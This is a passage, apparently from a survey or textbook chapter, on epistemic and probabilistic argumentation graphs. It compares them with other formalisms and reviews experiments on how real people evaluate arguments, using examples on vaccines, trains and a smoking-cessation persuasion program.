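The direction of an influence can also change with the strength of a single belief. Mark, a school leaver, is choosing which universities to apply to before his exam results arrive. If his belief that he will get good grades is 0.2 or less, he applies only to his fourth choice. Between 0.2 and 0.5 he applies to his third and fourth, between 0.5 and 0.8 to his second and third, and from 0.8 upwards to his first and second. He applies to his third choice only in the middle of the range, so neither + nor − fits the arrow from his grades to that choice at every level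 of belief.

### Survey scales and entailment

People usually report their beliefs on a scale with a few points, so Hunter and colleagues also define a restricted language in which probabilities come from a finite set of values. The set must be closed under addition and subtraction wherever the result lies between 0 and 1. The set {0, 0.5, 0.75, 1} fails because it lacks 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and adding 0.25 fixes this. The set must also contain 1. The set {0, 0.9} is closed, but no combination of its members sums to 1, so it permits no belief distribution. The seven-point scale of the vaccine dialogues, which has steps of 1/6, meets both requirements.

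With finitely many values there are finitely many distributions (on the seven-point scale, 1,716 for three arguments and 54,264 for four), so a computer can check each one against a constraint. Every inequality also becomes a list of alternatives. On the scale {0, 0.5, 1}, for example, p(A) > 0 means "p(A) = 0.5 or p(A) = 1". Hunter and colleagues prove that the restricted language is equivalent to ordinary propositional logic, so existing solvers can reason with it.

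A set of constraints entails a further constraint if every distribution that satisfies the set also satisfies the further one. Terry's constraints 1 and 3 entail p(A) ≤ 0.675, since p(B) is at least 0.65 and p(C) is at least 0. While these constraints hold, arguments about the app or the train's speed cannot raise Terry's belief in A above 0.675. Entailment can also relate arguments that have no arrow between them. If believing X requires believing Y, and believing Y excludes believing Z, then p(X) > 0.5 → p(Z) ≤ 0.5 follows. A modeller can also use entailment to find redundant constraints.

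A coarse scale can produce conclusions that the listener's answers do not justify. On the scale {0, 0.5, 1}, the constraint P(A) ≠ 0.5 entails that P(A) is 0 or 1, which means the listener is certain about A. But a listener with P(A) = 0.9 also satisfies the constraint, and is not certain. Adding 0.25 and 0.75 to the scale blocks this inference.

### Comparing constraints with arrows

The constraints of an epistemic graph need not match its arrows. A graph may come from an expert or from the logical content of the arguments, while the constraints describe one listener. Hunter and colleagues therefore define several tests that compare the constraints with the graph.

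Argument coverage concerns whether the constraints limit the belief in an argument. An argument has default coverage if the constraints alone exclude at least one value for it. Terry's A and B have default coverage because P(A) cannot exceed 0.675 and P(B) cannot be below 0.65. C and D do not, because each can take any value from 0 to 1 for some choice of the other beliefs. Any coverage they have depends on beliefs in other arguments. A set of arguments fully covers X if every permitted combination of beliefs in the set excludes some value for X, and partially covers X if at least one combination does. A, B and C partially cover D. With P(A) = 0.45, P(B) = 0.65 and P(C) = 0.2, constraint 2 limits P(D) to at most 0.875, but if P(A) were 0.575, it would impose no limit.

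If an argument has default coverage below 0.5, a constraint fixes the listener's disbelief in it, so a persuader who presents it is probably wasting a move. The persuader cannot use the model to predict the listener's view of an argument that has no coverage.

Relation coverage is about whether one belief affects another. A relation from X to Y is effective if, for some setting of the remaining beliefs, changing the belief in X changes which values are possible for the belief in Y. In Terry's case, the relation from D to A is effective. With the same beliefs in B and C as before, P(D) = 0.5 excludes P(A) = 0.05, but P(D) = 0.3 allows it. In Jill's case, an arrow from C to A would be ineffective because none of her constraints involves C. A relation can also fail this test because another constraint fixes the belief in X. Hunter and colleagues therefore also let the modeller run the test on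 a chosen part of what the constraints entail, and they call a relation that passes this weaker test semi-effective.

Hunter and colleagues classify semi-effective relations by type, using deliberately weak tests. The relation from X to Y counts as attacking if believing X never raises belief in Y above 0.5 when the constraints had kept it at or below 0.5. It counts as supporting if believing X never lowers belief in Y in the corresponding way. A relation is called "dependent" if it passes neither test and "subtle" if it passes both. The tests require only that X not have the opposite effect, because attackers often act in combination, or are outweighed by a strong supporter, and then have no visible effect of their own.

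Whether one argument supports or attacks another can depend on which constraints the modeller examines. In one of their examples, X is one of two supporters of Y, but X also supports Z, which attacks Y. For instance, X could be "the train is running ahead of its schedule", Y "it will arrive on time" and Z "it will have to wait at a signal". If the modeller looks only at the constraints that link X, Y and Z to Y's acceptance, X supports Y. If the modeller looks at all the constraints, believing X entails believing Z and disbelieving Y, so X attacks Y.

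Terry's constraints show another weakness in the test. Let P(B) = 1, P(C) = 0.2 and P(D) = 0.5. The ceiling on P(A) is then 0.4, so Terry does not believe A. The test replaces P(B) = 1 with the assumption only that Terry believes B. P(B) might then be as low as 0.65, which would raise the ceiling to 0.575, and Terry might believe A. B therefore fails the test for an attacker, even though constraint 1 lowers the ceiling on P(A) whenever P(B) rises, because the test considers only whether Terry believes B and not how strongly. Hunter and colleagues have a finer test, in which more belief in an attacker must always mean less belief in its target. Terry's constraints fail that test too, because they give ranges within which P(A) can move freely.

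A case study on dental check-ups illustrates why a mismatch matters. The system wants the user to believe A, which B would help to establish. In the graph, F supports B and E attacks it, but the constraints for this user mention only F. Hunter and colleagues contrast two ways of predicting what happens if the system presents F and the user comes to believe it to degree 0.8. An optimistic system trusts the constraints and expects belief in A to rise from 0.3 to 0.85. A pessimistic system suspects that the constraints are incomplete and that E still holds B down, and it expects no change in A. On another line of argument, where the arrow and the constraint agree, both systems predict the same modest rise to 0.55. (The figures are invented for the example.)

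### Doubting that an argument counts against another

Jill ignores C altogether, but a listener can also be unsure whether one argument counts against another. *Belief in Attacks in Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation* (Polberg, Hunter and Thimm, 2017) describes someone listening to a political discussion on the radio. One speaker argues that taxes on the rich should go up because the economy is doing badly and the rich pay too little tax. Another replies that, according to government statistics, the rich are increasingly moving abroad. A third cites World Bank data suggesting that the economy is improving. The listener has found World Bank predictions unreliable, so she has little belief in the third argument. She believes the emigration statistics but doubts that they count against raising taxes, so she may still believe that taxes on the rich should go up.

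Polberg and colleagues represent her with two distributions, one over sets of arguments and one over sets of attacks. They then rewrite the earlier conditions so that an attack counts only if the listener believes in it. Coherence, for instance, requires P(X) ≤ 1 − P(Y) only where the belief that X attacks Y is above 0.5. Suppose the radio listener gives the statistics 0.9, the tax rise 0.8, and the attack between them 0.2. Her beliefs violate the original condition, since 0.9 + 0.8 exceeds 1, but they satisfy the revised one because her belief in the attack is below 0.5.

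Polberg and colleagues offer conditions for both sides of a dispute over whether belief in an attack should depend on belief in the attacker. They illustrate independence with two witnesses to a robbery, one of whom says that the robber fled by car and the other by bicycle. A person can see that the statements conflict without believing either witness. But if a program has derived the graph from a logical knowledge base, one might expect belief in an attack to depend on belief in the attacker. The strictest condition of this kind sets the two beliefs equal, and the radio listener's beliefs violate it.

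The witness example also shows how this method differs from the constellations approach, which assigns probabilities to whole graphs. In that approach, an attack can be present in a graph only if both of its arguments are, so its probability cannot exceed that of either argument. The approach therefore cannot represent a listener who is sure that the two witnesses conflict but distrusts both.

Belief in attacks gives the doctor another way to describe a parent who accepts that the vaccine contains mercury but still thinks it safe, since such a parent may doubt the attack itself. Most of the revised conditions treat this doubt rather crudely, because a belief in the attack of 0.51 has the same effect as a belief of 1, and a belief of 0.49 has none. Epistemic constraints can express a gradual influence, but they refer only to beliefs in arguments, and Hunter and colleagues leave combining them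 with belief in attacks to future work.

### Other ways to model the same listener

Several older formalisms also describe how one statement influences another. Applied to Terry, they need different inputs and give different kinds of answer:

| Formalism | What the modeller supplies | What it gives for Terry's belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic graph | Any number of constraints | A range, which may be a single value |
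| Bayesian network | Probabilities for B, C and D, and one for A under each of their eight combinations | One probability |
| Abstract dialectical framework | A complete rule for accepting A, given B, C and D | Accepted, rejected or undecided |
| Weighted semantics | A base score for each argument and one formula for the whole graph | Usually one strength |

A Bayesian network is a graph without cycles in which each node is a variable and each arrow marks a direct influence. If B, C and D are independent, a network for Terry needs 3 + 8 = 11 probabilities. These determine the whole distribution, including which beliefs go together and how probable A would be if C were certainly true. Constraints don't determine that probability without a separate rule for changing beliefs. However, the modeller has to supply all 11 numbers for the network, even when they know only that Terry averages two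 objections.

Hunter and colleagues add that a Bayesian network takes in new information by treating a variable as settled, whereas a persuader may want to lower a belief from 0.7 to 0.3. This is true of the standard method, but some extensions handle uncertain evidence and others allow sets of probabilities. Hunter and colleagues also say that Bayesian networks are for modelling how people should reason, and epistemic graphs for modelling how they do. This distinction is not strict either, since Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, use Bayesian networks to simulate how beliefs change when agents in a social network exchange arguments for and against a claim. A modeller can also combine the two traditions, and *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) reviews translations in both directions between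 argument models and Bayesian networks.

An abstract dialectical framework gives each argument its own acceptance condition, a logical formula over the arguments with arrows into it. *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks are Boolean Networks* (2024) explains that the frameworks' inventors wanted to unify the many variants of Dung's graphs. Such a framework can easily express that the Red team is accepted if C, D and exactly one of E and F are accepted. Jill's beliefs are harder to express. If she believes D to degree 0.9 and B to degree 0.6, the framework counts both as accepted and cannot compare them. Weighted versions allow degrees, but their conditions must return an exact value for every combination of inputs, so the modeller cannot conveniently record that a listener who believes B disbelieves A to some unknown degree. The conditions must also be complete, and they can refer only to arguments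 with an arrow to the one in question.

Weighted semantics give each argument a base score, which is its strength before the other arguments are considered. A formula then raises the score if the argument has strong supporters and lowers it if it has strong attackers. Hunter and colleagues object that, because the same formula applies to the whole graph, two arguments with equal base scores and the same attackers and supporters must end up equally strong, even if the listener treats them differently. They also object that a strength has no fixed meaning, while a probability above 0.5 always means belief.

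Recent work shows that a modeller can fit these semantics to individuals more closely than the objection suggests. Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, draw a separate weighted graph for each citizen. In their example, an Israeli and a Palestinian consider two clauses of a peace agreement, a stop to settlement building and official Palestinian recognition of Israel. Each endorses the clause that the other opposes, so an arrow that is an attack in one graph is a support in the other. The computed strengths still rank the agreement with both clauses second of four for each citizen, which makes it a candidate for compromise. Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, adjust the base scores instead. Their example is a robot that must choose how fast to feed a patient. Fast feeding wins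 by 0.505 to 0.5 when every base score is 0.5, but slow feeding wins by 0.54 to 0.45 when the scores are set for a user who puts safety first and enjoyment last.

Both methods give each agent its own inputs but use the same formula for everyone. One can delete D's arrow for Jack and lower B's score for Jill, but one cannot directly add a rule such as "Jill believes A whenever she believes D more than B", which holds only if the formula produces it. The base scores of Civit and colleagues also express what a user cares about rather than what the user believes. Some frameworks no longer use single values. *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025) describes one that computes an interval for each argument's strength, though only for graphs of support.

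The freedom of epistemic graphs is also a drawback, because a graph with few constraints predicts very little, and one with many hand-written constraints can be made to fit almost any listener after the fact. A gradual semantics, by contrast, gives a prediction for any graph once its base scores are set.

### Reasons and regularities

Hunter and colleagues want the modeller to understand the reasons for a listener's beliefs, but a constraint on its own only specifies which combinations of beliefs the listener may hold. As they point out, p(A) < 0.5 ∨ p(B) < 0.5 does not show which argument attacks the other. Writing the constraint as an if-then rule does not help, because p(B) > 0.5 → p(A) ≤ 0.5 and p(A) > 0.5 → p(B) ≤ 0.5 have exactly the same satisfying distributions. The direction of a reason matters because it affects how the listener's beliefs change. If a parent rejects the vaccine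 because of mercury, removing that worry should weaken the rejection, but if the parent rejected the vaccine first and took up mercury to defend that position, removing the worry may change nothing.

For example, the first parent in the vaccine dialogues gave up the mercury argument and still rejected the vaccine. Throughout, this parent's beliefs in the mercury argument and in the vaccine's safety summed to at most 1, as the constraint requires. A doctor who took that constraint to mean that mercury was the parent's reason for rejecting the vaccine would have expected the reply to achieve much more than it did.

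The graph's arrows give a direction that the constraints lack, which is one reason to keep both. But an arrow drawn by an expert shows which argument counts against which, and a particular listener may respond to something else. Constraints learnt from survey answers tell us even less about a listener's reasons. *A Filtering-based General Approach to Learning Rational Constraints of Epistemic Graphs* (2022) warns that they may be irrational if the learning method ignores the graph.

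A modeller can better represent the reason behind a constraint by including that reason as an argument in the model. Hunter and colleagues give the example of Mary and Jane, who are buying drinks and snacks for a party on a limited budget. One version of the model has a constraint that they must reject at least one of three purchases. Another adds the argument "our budget is limited" and a constraint that they must reject at least one purchase if they believe it. When Mary finds some spare money in her backpack, the first version's constraint is wrong, and nothing in the model shows why. In the second version, the money is added as an argument that attacks the one about the budget, and the restriction no longer applies.

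The same step would improve the model of Jack. His constraint leaves out the app without recording that he distrusts it because of past experience. If the modeller adds the argument "the app is often wrong", and lets D affect A only when Jack does not believe that argument, the modeller can predict what Jack would do if he learned that the app had improved. The modeller would still be guessing that past experience is the reason he distrusts it, because Jack would give the same answers at any one moment if he disliked the app for some other reason and cited its errors only when asked.

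## How real reasoners depart from the ideal, and why the cause is hard to identify

Unlike the invented vaccine and train examples, experiments with real participants show which departures from the ideal are common and how large they are, but they provide less evidence about the causes. A persuader needs to know the cause because a bias, a misreading and an unspoken objection each needs a different reply.

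### A defence restores only part of the belief

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and showed them short arguments in English. One of the six sets went roughly as follows:

- A: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
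- B: Alex got a new battery today, so the battery is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so Alex did not get a new battery.

This is the same chain as in the vaccine example, C → B → A. Participants rated the conclusion of A on a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), first with A alone, then with A and B, and then with all three arguments. Across the six sets, the average rating was 5.9 for A alone, fell to 4.0 when B appeared, and rose to 5.2 when C appeared. An ideal reasoner accepts A both when it stands alone and when C defends it, so we would expect a full recovery, but the average remained 0.7 below its original level.

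Rahwan and colleagues suggest that participants could think of objections to A from the start but set them aside for the sake of the experiment. Once the experimenter raised one objection, some participants let their own affect their answers. If that is right, a persuader should avoid raising an objection even when they have a good answer to it, which is the advice Rahwan and colleagues give designers of persuasive programs. The doctor in the vaccine example would then do better not to mention mercury unless the parent does.

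Their own data suggest a simpler explanation. A separate group of 18 people rated the conclusion of B at 5.1 on its own and at 4.1 when they also saw C. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so C made people undecided about B rather than leading them to reject it. If belief in A depends on how firmly people reject B, that belief should recover only partly, even without hidden objections.

Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the study online and tested the hidden-objection explanation in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*. They recruited 130 volunteers for each of three experiments. In the direct replication, which had 103 complete responses, the average rating was 5.61 for A alone and 5.21 after C, so the effect replicated, though it was smaller than in Dubai.

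In another experiment, participants saw all three arguments at once and gave a single rating. They should have been more confident than people who met the arguments one by one, because no objection came as a surprise. Their average rating was 5.12, which was not significantly different from the other group's 5.21. In the remaining experiment, participants first read general statements of the arguments, for instance that a garage cannot change a battery when it is closed. The researchers expected them to give lower initial ratings than the replication group, because they already knew what could go wrong, and higher final ratings. Both ratings were higher, and the gap between them was about as large as before.

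These results count against the hidden-objection explanation but do not rule it out. More people dropped out of the all-at-once experiment (26 per cent) than out of the other two, and Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that a harder task may push ratings towards the middle of the scale. They also question whether the participants had the chain C → B → A in mind. The conclusion of C contradicts a premise of B, but one could equally say that the premise of B contradicts C. For someone who takes B and C to attack each other, {A, C} and {B} are both preferred extensions and the grounded extension is empty. An ideal reasoner would then give A a lower rating. Cramer and Guillaume found in an earlier experiment that some people read the attacks this way.

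### The same structure, judged differently by topic

In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren wrote short texts about a weather forecast, a political debate, a used car and a romantic relationship, keeping the logical structure the same where they could. In the basic version of each text, two people disagree and there is a reason to trust the second more. In the car text, for example, a salesperson says a car needs little work, and a mechanic recommended by a friend says it needs a lot. The extended version adds a reason for doubt, such as the friend phoning to say the mechanic has made unnecessary repairs. According to the formal theory, a reader should side with the second speaker in the basic version and be undecided in the extended one.

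Of the 366 people who began the experiment, 199 failed an English test and 6 did not finish. The other 161 each read one of the eight texts and chose a position:

| Topic | Basic version: sided with second speaker | Basic version: undecided | Extended version: sided with second speaker | Extended version: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 50% | 45% | 21% | 63% |
| Politics | 63% | 32% | 11% | 68% |
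| Used car | 68% | 32% | 24% | 52% |
| Romance | 69% | 19% | 36% | 16% |

The theory predicts the most common answer in seven of the eight texts. In the extended romance text, 48 per cent sided with the first speaker. That text also had a slightly different logical form, so its topic may not explain this result.

The weather and car texts have the same formal structure in both versions. More readers were undecided about the basic weather text (9 of 20) than about the basic car text (7 of 22). Most of the undecided weather readers gave reasons specific to weather, such as "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate", while undecided readers of the car text mostly said that they lacked information. However, the samples were small, and the statistical test across the four basic texts found no effect of topic.

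Answers to a question about trust give stronger evidence that topic matters. Participants rated from 1 to 7 their agreement that the second speaker was more trustworthy than the first. The median was 6.5 for the basic car text and 2 for the formally equivalent romance text, yet almost the same share sided with the second speaker in both. The theory derives that choice from greater trust in the second speaker. For romance, it therefore predicted the right answer from a premise that most participants rejected, which a modeller would miss by checking only their final positions.

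### Which semantics fits best

Dung's semantics differ in which arguments they let a reasoner accept when arguments attack each other, and several studies have examined which semantics people follow. Rahwan and colleagues gave another 47 participants either a simple chain, in which C attacks B and B attacks A, or a graph in which C and D both attack B and also attack each other. The grounded extension of the second graph is empty because it has to start from an unattacked argument, and the graph has none. Every preferred extension contains A, because accepting either C or D defeats B. Participants' belief in A recovered as well in the second graph as in the simple chain, which favours the preferred extensions.

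A study by Cramer and Guillaume, described in their technical report *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), was less favourable to preferred extensions. They asked 61 undergraduates to imagine an island where the inhabitants gave conflicting information about buried treasure. Each student judged arguments from six of twelve graphs, first alone and then after a group discussion meant to encourage careful thought. *SCF2* (2019), a technical report on the semantics of that name, reports that the grounded extension, CF2 and SCF2 all predicted the students' judgements better than preferred extensions did.

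The two studies can be reconciled, because CF2 fits the findings of both. Researchers designed CF2 for graphs with odd-length cycles of attacks, where preferred extensions give counterintuitive results. In the Dubai graph with two defenders that attack each other, CF2 also leads a reasoner to accept A. But the students had a drawing of each graph and a group to discuss it with, and a persuader's listener usually has neither.

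Toniolo, Norman and Oren (2018), in *Enumerating Preferred Extensions*, tested whether people find a conclusion more believable when more of a graph's preferred extensions contain it, such as three out of four rather than one. People tended to agree with a version of Thimm's probabilistic semantics, and used much the same rules of thumb as they do for probabilities. This supports treating degrees of belief as probabilities, though those rules of thumb may include the usual mistakes about probability.

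### People see different graphs in the same dialogue

In all of these studies, the researchers decided which arguments attack which. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter asked the participants instead. They recruited 69 people online and collected 40 responses to each of two dialogues about flu vaccines, one on whether hospital staff need the vaccine and one on whether it is safe for children. At each of a dialogue's five stages, participants rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale, explained their ratings, and said whether later statements were reasons for or against earlier ones.

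The answers differed widely, even for pairs of statements that seem plainly opposed. The table shows how participants described the relation from the later statement to the earlier one, averaged over the stages:

| Later statement | Earlier statement | Reason against | Reason for | Related, unsure how | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff are often exposed to flu, so the vaccine would be good for them | Hospital staff do not need the vaccine | 60.5% | 31.5% | 8% | 0% |
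| The children's vaccine contains no mercury compounds | The vaccine contains mercury compounds | 65% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Thimerosal was gone from the children's vaccine over 15 years ago | The vaccine contains thimerosal, a mercury compound | 50% | 32.5% | 10% | 7.5% |

In the hospital dialogue, no more than half of the participants recognised all the intended attacks at any one stage, and only 30 per cent did at the last. Confusion about the task probably explains some of this. At the first stage, equal numbers of participants called the opening reply a reason for the opening claim and a reason against it. But some of the unexpected readings make sense. A few participants took the removal of thimerosal as an admission that it was harmful, so a statement meant to reassure them made them more worried.

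Polberg and Hunter then checked how often the ratings met the conditions on belief distributions from the earlier section. The ratings met the rationality condition, under which nobody believes both an argument and its attacker, at a rate close to 78 per cent, the rate at which people chose conflict-free arguments in an experiment by Rosenfeld and Kraus (2015). The ratings met the stricter conditions less often, and hardly ever met justifiability, which combines coherence with optimism.

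The rate of 78 per cent is perhaps only 15 percentage points better than chance. A person who picked levels at random would satisfy rationality for a single attack 82 per cent of the time, because only 9 of the 49 possible pairs of ratings put both arguments above the midpoint. With more attacks, the condition is harder to meet by chance. On the attacks that Polberg and Hunter intended in the hospital dialogue, random ratings would satisfy it at 46 per cent of final stages and at about 63 per cent of stages overall.

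The ratings give clearer support for degrees of belief. During the hospital dialogue, 77.5 per cent of participants used at least four of the seven levels, so a scheme with only "accepted", "rejected" and "undecided" would lose information about most of them.

Rosenfeld and Kraus studied which arguments people choose to use, which matters for predicting a listener's next objection. According to Polberg and Hunter, participants read six scenarios and chose one of four arguments to use next, and in a later experiment they discussed flu vaccination with a chat program, where both sides could use only a fixed list. Rosenfeld and Kraus also annotated real conversations. A large share of people's choices, in some cases the majority, did not match the grounded, preferred or stable extensions.

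It is hard to say how far this result counts against the semantics, because Rosenfeld and Kraus drew the graphs themselves or had annotators draw them, and participants had little chance to explain their choices. In one scenario, someone proposes buying an SUV and another person replies that it is too expensive. Rosenfeld and Kraus treated the reply as a one-way attack on the proposal, but Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues observe that a participant could see two opposed conclusions that attack each other. A participant who seems not to follow the semantics may therefore be reasoning correctly about a different graph.

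### Rachel, Robin and Morgan

The same difficulty arises within a single conversation. Hunter and colleagues imagine a program that tries to persuade three smokers to quit. Each smoker can pick objections from a menu and say how much they agree with the program's replies.

Rachel picks two objections, that she would gain weight and that anxiety would affect her. She agrees with the reply about weight. For the anxiety, the program recommends yoga classes, because they have appealed to earlier users. Rachel strongly disagrees and ends the conversation before the program can use its other reply to the anxiety objection. She uses a wheelchair and the classes would not suit her, but the program has no information about this.

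Robin fears any change in weight and picks two contradictory objections, one about gaining weight and one about losing it. The program answers both, and Robin moderately agrees and is persuaded. Morgan picks the same objections as Rachel, accepts the reply about weight, and rejects both replies about anxiety. By the rules of Dung's graphs, Morgan should not accept the advice to quit, because an objection to it still stands. He accepts the advice anyway because weight was his main worry.

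By the program's standards, all three seem somewhat irrational. Rachel rejects an argument that nothing in the graph attacks, Robin holds incompatible objections, and Morgan agrees despite an unanswered objection. Each has an understandable reason. Someone who doesn't know how quitting will affect their weight can consistently fear both outcomes, and Morgan cares more about one objection than the other.

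Four kinds of cause can produce a belief that looks irrational from outside:

| Cause | Example | What should change the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A parent keeps rejecting the vaccine after giving up the reason for rejecting it | Possibly nothing that answers the stated reason |
| Limited attention or inference | A listener knows two facts but has not put them together | Spelling out the step, with no new information |
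| An enthymeme completed differently | A listener takes "do not need the vaccine" to mean "should not have to get it" | Stating the missing premise |
| An argument the modeller has not seen | Rachel's reason for rejecting yoga | Answering that argument |

The third example comes from the explanations Polberg and Hunter collected. One participant agreed that hospital staff do not need the vaccine, because nobody should require them to have it, and also agreed that the vaccine would be good for them. The ratings violate the rationality condition, but the two beliefs are compatible.

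The same study shows why asking for reasons does not always reveal unseen arguments. Eight participants in one dialogue and five in the other gave an opinion on a statement that was new to them, but explained it only by saying, in effect, that they agreed or that it was false. They may have had reasons that they could not or did not want to share. Hunter and colleagues mention a patient who hides an embarrassing fact from a doctor even though it affects the diagnosis.

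Unseen objections can explain any set of accepted arguments unless it contains both an argument and its attacker. Suppose a listener accepts exactly the arguments in some set S, and no argument in S attacks another. The modeller can add to the graph one private objection against each argument outside S, with nothing attacking these objections. The objections defeat everything outside S, so the members of S have no undefeated attackers. The grounded extension of the enlarged graph then consists of S and the private objections, so the listener's beliefs look ideal. But if the listener accepts both an argument and its attacker, no added objection helps, because an ideal reasoner never accepts both. The modeller should then suspect that the listener read the arguments differently, was inattentive or is biased.

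### Two explanations for one number

Suppose the program learns that Rachel's belief in Y, the argument for the yoga classes, is 0.2, but nothing in the program's graph attacks Y. Two explanations fit her low belief equally well.

One possibility is that Rachel has a private objection X to Y, which she believes to degree 0.8. Coherence then requires P(Y) ≤ 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and semi-optimism requires P(Y) ≥ 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so her belief in Y must be exactly 0.2.

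The other is that Rachel has no objection but changes her mind slowly. She began with no belief in Y, and each argument in its favour moves her a fifth of the remaining distance towards 1. After one argument her belief is 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. (This is a simple case of the formulas for resistance to change that come up with updating.)

Asking how strongly she believed the claim before she heard the argument would separate the two explanations. A slow listener would have started at 0, and a listener who had the objection in mind would have started at 0.2. But that difference is only about one step on a seven-point scale. The average change over the whole hospital dialogue was smaller than one step, and Polberg and Hunter warn that some of the changes they recorded may be noise. A single before-and-after comparison would therefore be weak evidence.

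A further argument can produce a larger difference. The program could mention that earlier users found the classes helpful, which supports Y but has nothing to do with wheelchairs. Or it could say that there is a seated class, which answers the objection directly. The table shows Rachel's belief in Y after each of these, starting from 0.2:

| Listener | After "earlier users found them helpful" | After "there is a seated class" |
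|---|---|---|
| No objection, moves slowly | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Objection, gives it up readily | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Objection, gives it up slowly | 0.2 | 0.36 |

The slow listener moves P(Y) a fifth of the way from 0.2 to 1 in response to either argument, which gives 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36. A listener who readily gives up the objection, X, might lower P(X) from 0.8 to 0.1, which raises P(Y) to 0.9. A listener who gives it up slowly moves P(X) a fifth of the way from 0.8 to 0, so P(X) becomes 0.64 and P(Y) is also 0.36.

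The general recommendation is a better test than mentioning the seated class because it separates a listener with an objection from one without, however quickly the listener gives up the objection. If the program mentions the seated class and Rachel's belief rises to 0.36, she may have had no objection, or she may have had one and be giving it up slowly. The program can also make the general recommendation without guessing what the objection is. If the recommendation has no effect, the program should stop adding support for the classes and ask the listener what is wrong with them.

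The test still assumes that the table covers every possibility. A listener who has no objection but refuses to change her mind at all would also stay at 0.2. Rachel accepted the reply about weight straight away, which is some evidence that she does not resist everything the program tells her, but she may have believed that reply before she heard it.

### Graphs with arguments that may be missing

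The program can leave open whether Rachel has an objection. In an incomplete argument graph, the modeller marks some arguments or attacks as uncertain. Deciding whether each uncertain element is present produces an ordinary graph, called a completion. An argument is possibly accepted if an ideal reasoner would accept it in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if the reasoner would accept it in all of them.

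In Rachel's case, let X be the uncertain argument that the yoga classes do not suit her, which attacks Y if it is present. There are two completions:

- Without X, the yoga argument defeats the objection about anxiety. With the weight objection also answered, an ideal reasoner accepts the advice to quit.
- With X, the yoga argument fails, the objection about anxiety stands, and an ideal reasoner rejects the advice.

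The advice is therefore possibly but not necessarily accepted. If the program also gives its other reply to the anxiety objection, and X does not attack that reply, the advice is accepted in both completions. That is a reason to start with the other reply, or at least to offer both together, even though yoga has appealed to more past users.

Possible and necessary acceptance require no probabilities, which is useful when there is no estimate of how likely an objection is. If the program has an estimate, it can use the constellations approach instead.

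The method works only if the modeller is selective about which arguments to mark as uncertain. If every argument might have an unknown attacker, each one fails in some completion, so none is necessarily accepted. The number of completions also doubles with each uncertain argument, so twenty uncertain arguments give more than a million completions. The modeller also needs some idea of what each uncertain argument attacks, even if it is only a placeholder for an argument whose wording is unknown, which Rienstra and colleagues call a virtual argument.

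### Listeners who have not worked it out

An incomplete graph represents a modeller's lack of information about the listener. But a listener may have all the relevant information and still fail to draw the conclusion. Most accounts of argumentation based on classical logic ignore this possibility and assume that a reasoner can construct every argument that follows from its information and check that each argument's premises are consistent and all necessary. These checks are very demanding even for a computer.

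D'Agostino and Modgil, in *Classical logic, argument and dialectic* (2018), developed an account that a reasoner with limited resources can use. They dropped the requirement to check premises for consistency and superfluous parts, and separated the premises a reasoner accepts from those it only supposes for the sake of argument. They also identified a small set of arguments that a reasoner must construct for its conclusions to remain rational, for instance to avoid accepting contradictory claims.

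They also measure the depth of an argument, which is how many suppositions a reasoner has to nest inside one another. Robin's worry is a simple example. Suppose Robin believes three things:

1. Quitting will make me eat more or eat less.
2. If I eat more, my weight will change.
3. If I eat less, my weight will change.

It follows that Robin's weight will change. To see this, Robin has to suppose each case in turn and draw the same conclusion from it. This argument has depth one, so a reasoner limited to depth zero holds all three beliefs without reaching the conclusion. For any fixed depth, a computer can construct the arguments in a reasonable time, so a modeller can calculate what a listener of that depth would notice.

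We can therefore test for limited inference by going through the two cases aloud. A listener who just hadn't worked out the conclusion should accept it without any new information, while a listener who privately objects to one of the three beliefs should not. The test is less clear for bias, because a biased listener may follow each step and then start to doubt a belief that seemed certain a moment before.

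A modeller who uses depth in this way assumes that people find nested suppositions hard in roughly the way the theory describes. Tiredness and lack of interest can limit a listener just as much, but a logical measure of depth does not cover them. The participants in the experiments above were probably more attentive than most people. Cerutti and colleagues excluded more than half of the people who started, and Polberg and Hunter kept only 51 per cent of their responses after tests of language, attention and comprehension.

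### A limit on what behaviour can reveal

All these tests assume something about how the listener reasons, and a theorem about preferences suggests that some such assumption is unavoidable. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), considered an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation. The observer wants to divide this behaviour into the agent's preferences and a planner, the possibly faulty procedure that turns those preferences into actions.

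They proved that behaviour does not determine how to divide it into what a person wants and how they plan, because for any set of wants, some way of planning would produce the same behaviour. A person who goes on smoking may want to smoke and act accordingly, or may want to quit and plan badly. In the extreme case, the person wants the opposite of what their behaviour suggests and always picks the worst way of getting it. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some absurd divisions are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. The observer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong.

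The theorem is about preferences, not beliefs, so it does not directly apply to Rachel. But a similar problem arises for beliefs. If we don't restrict how Rachel might reason, her answers fit any private arguments, because we can always attribute to her a rule that ignores those arguments and yields the answers she gave. The tests for the yoga argument worked because we allowed only three kinds of listener, each with a fixed rule.

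Modellers can often defend the restrictions they use. It is reasonable to assume that people who state an objection usually hold it, that someone who changes their mind quickly on one topic is not extremely slow on a similar one, and that people follow the same rule from one minute to the next. Modellers can check these assumptions against data from other people. But an assumption may still be wrong about a particular listener, and more answers from that listener won't necessarily reveal the error.

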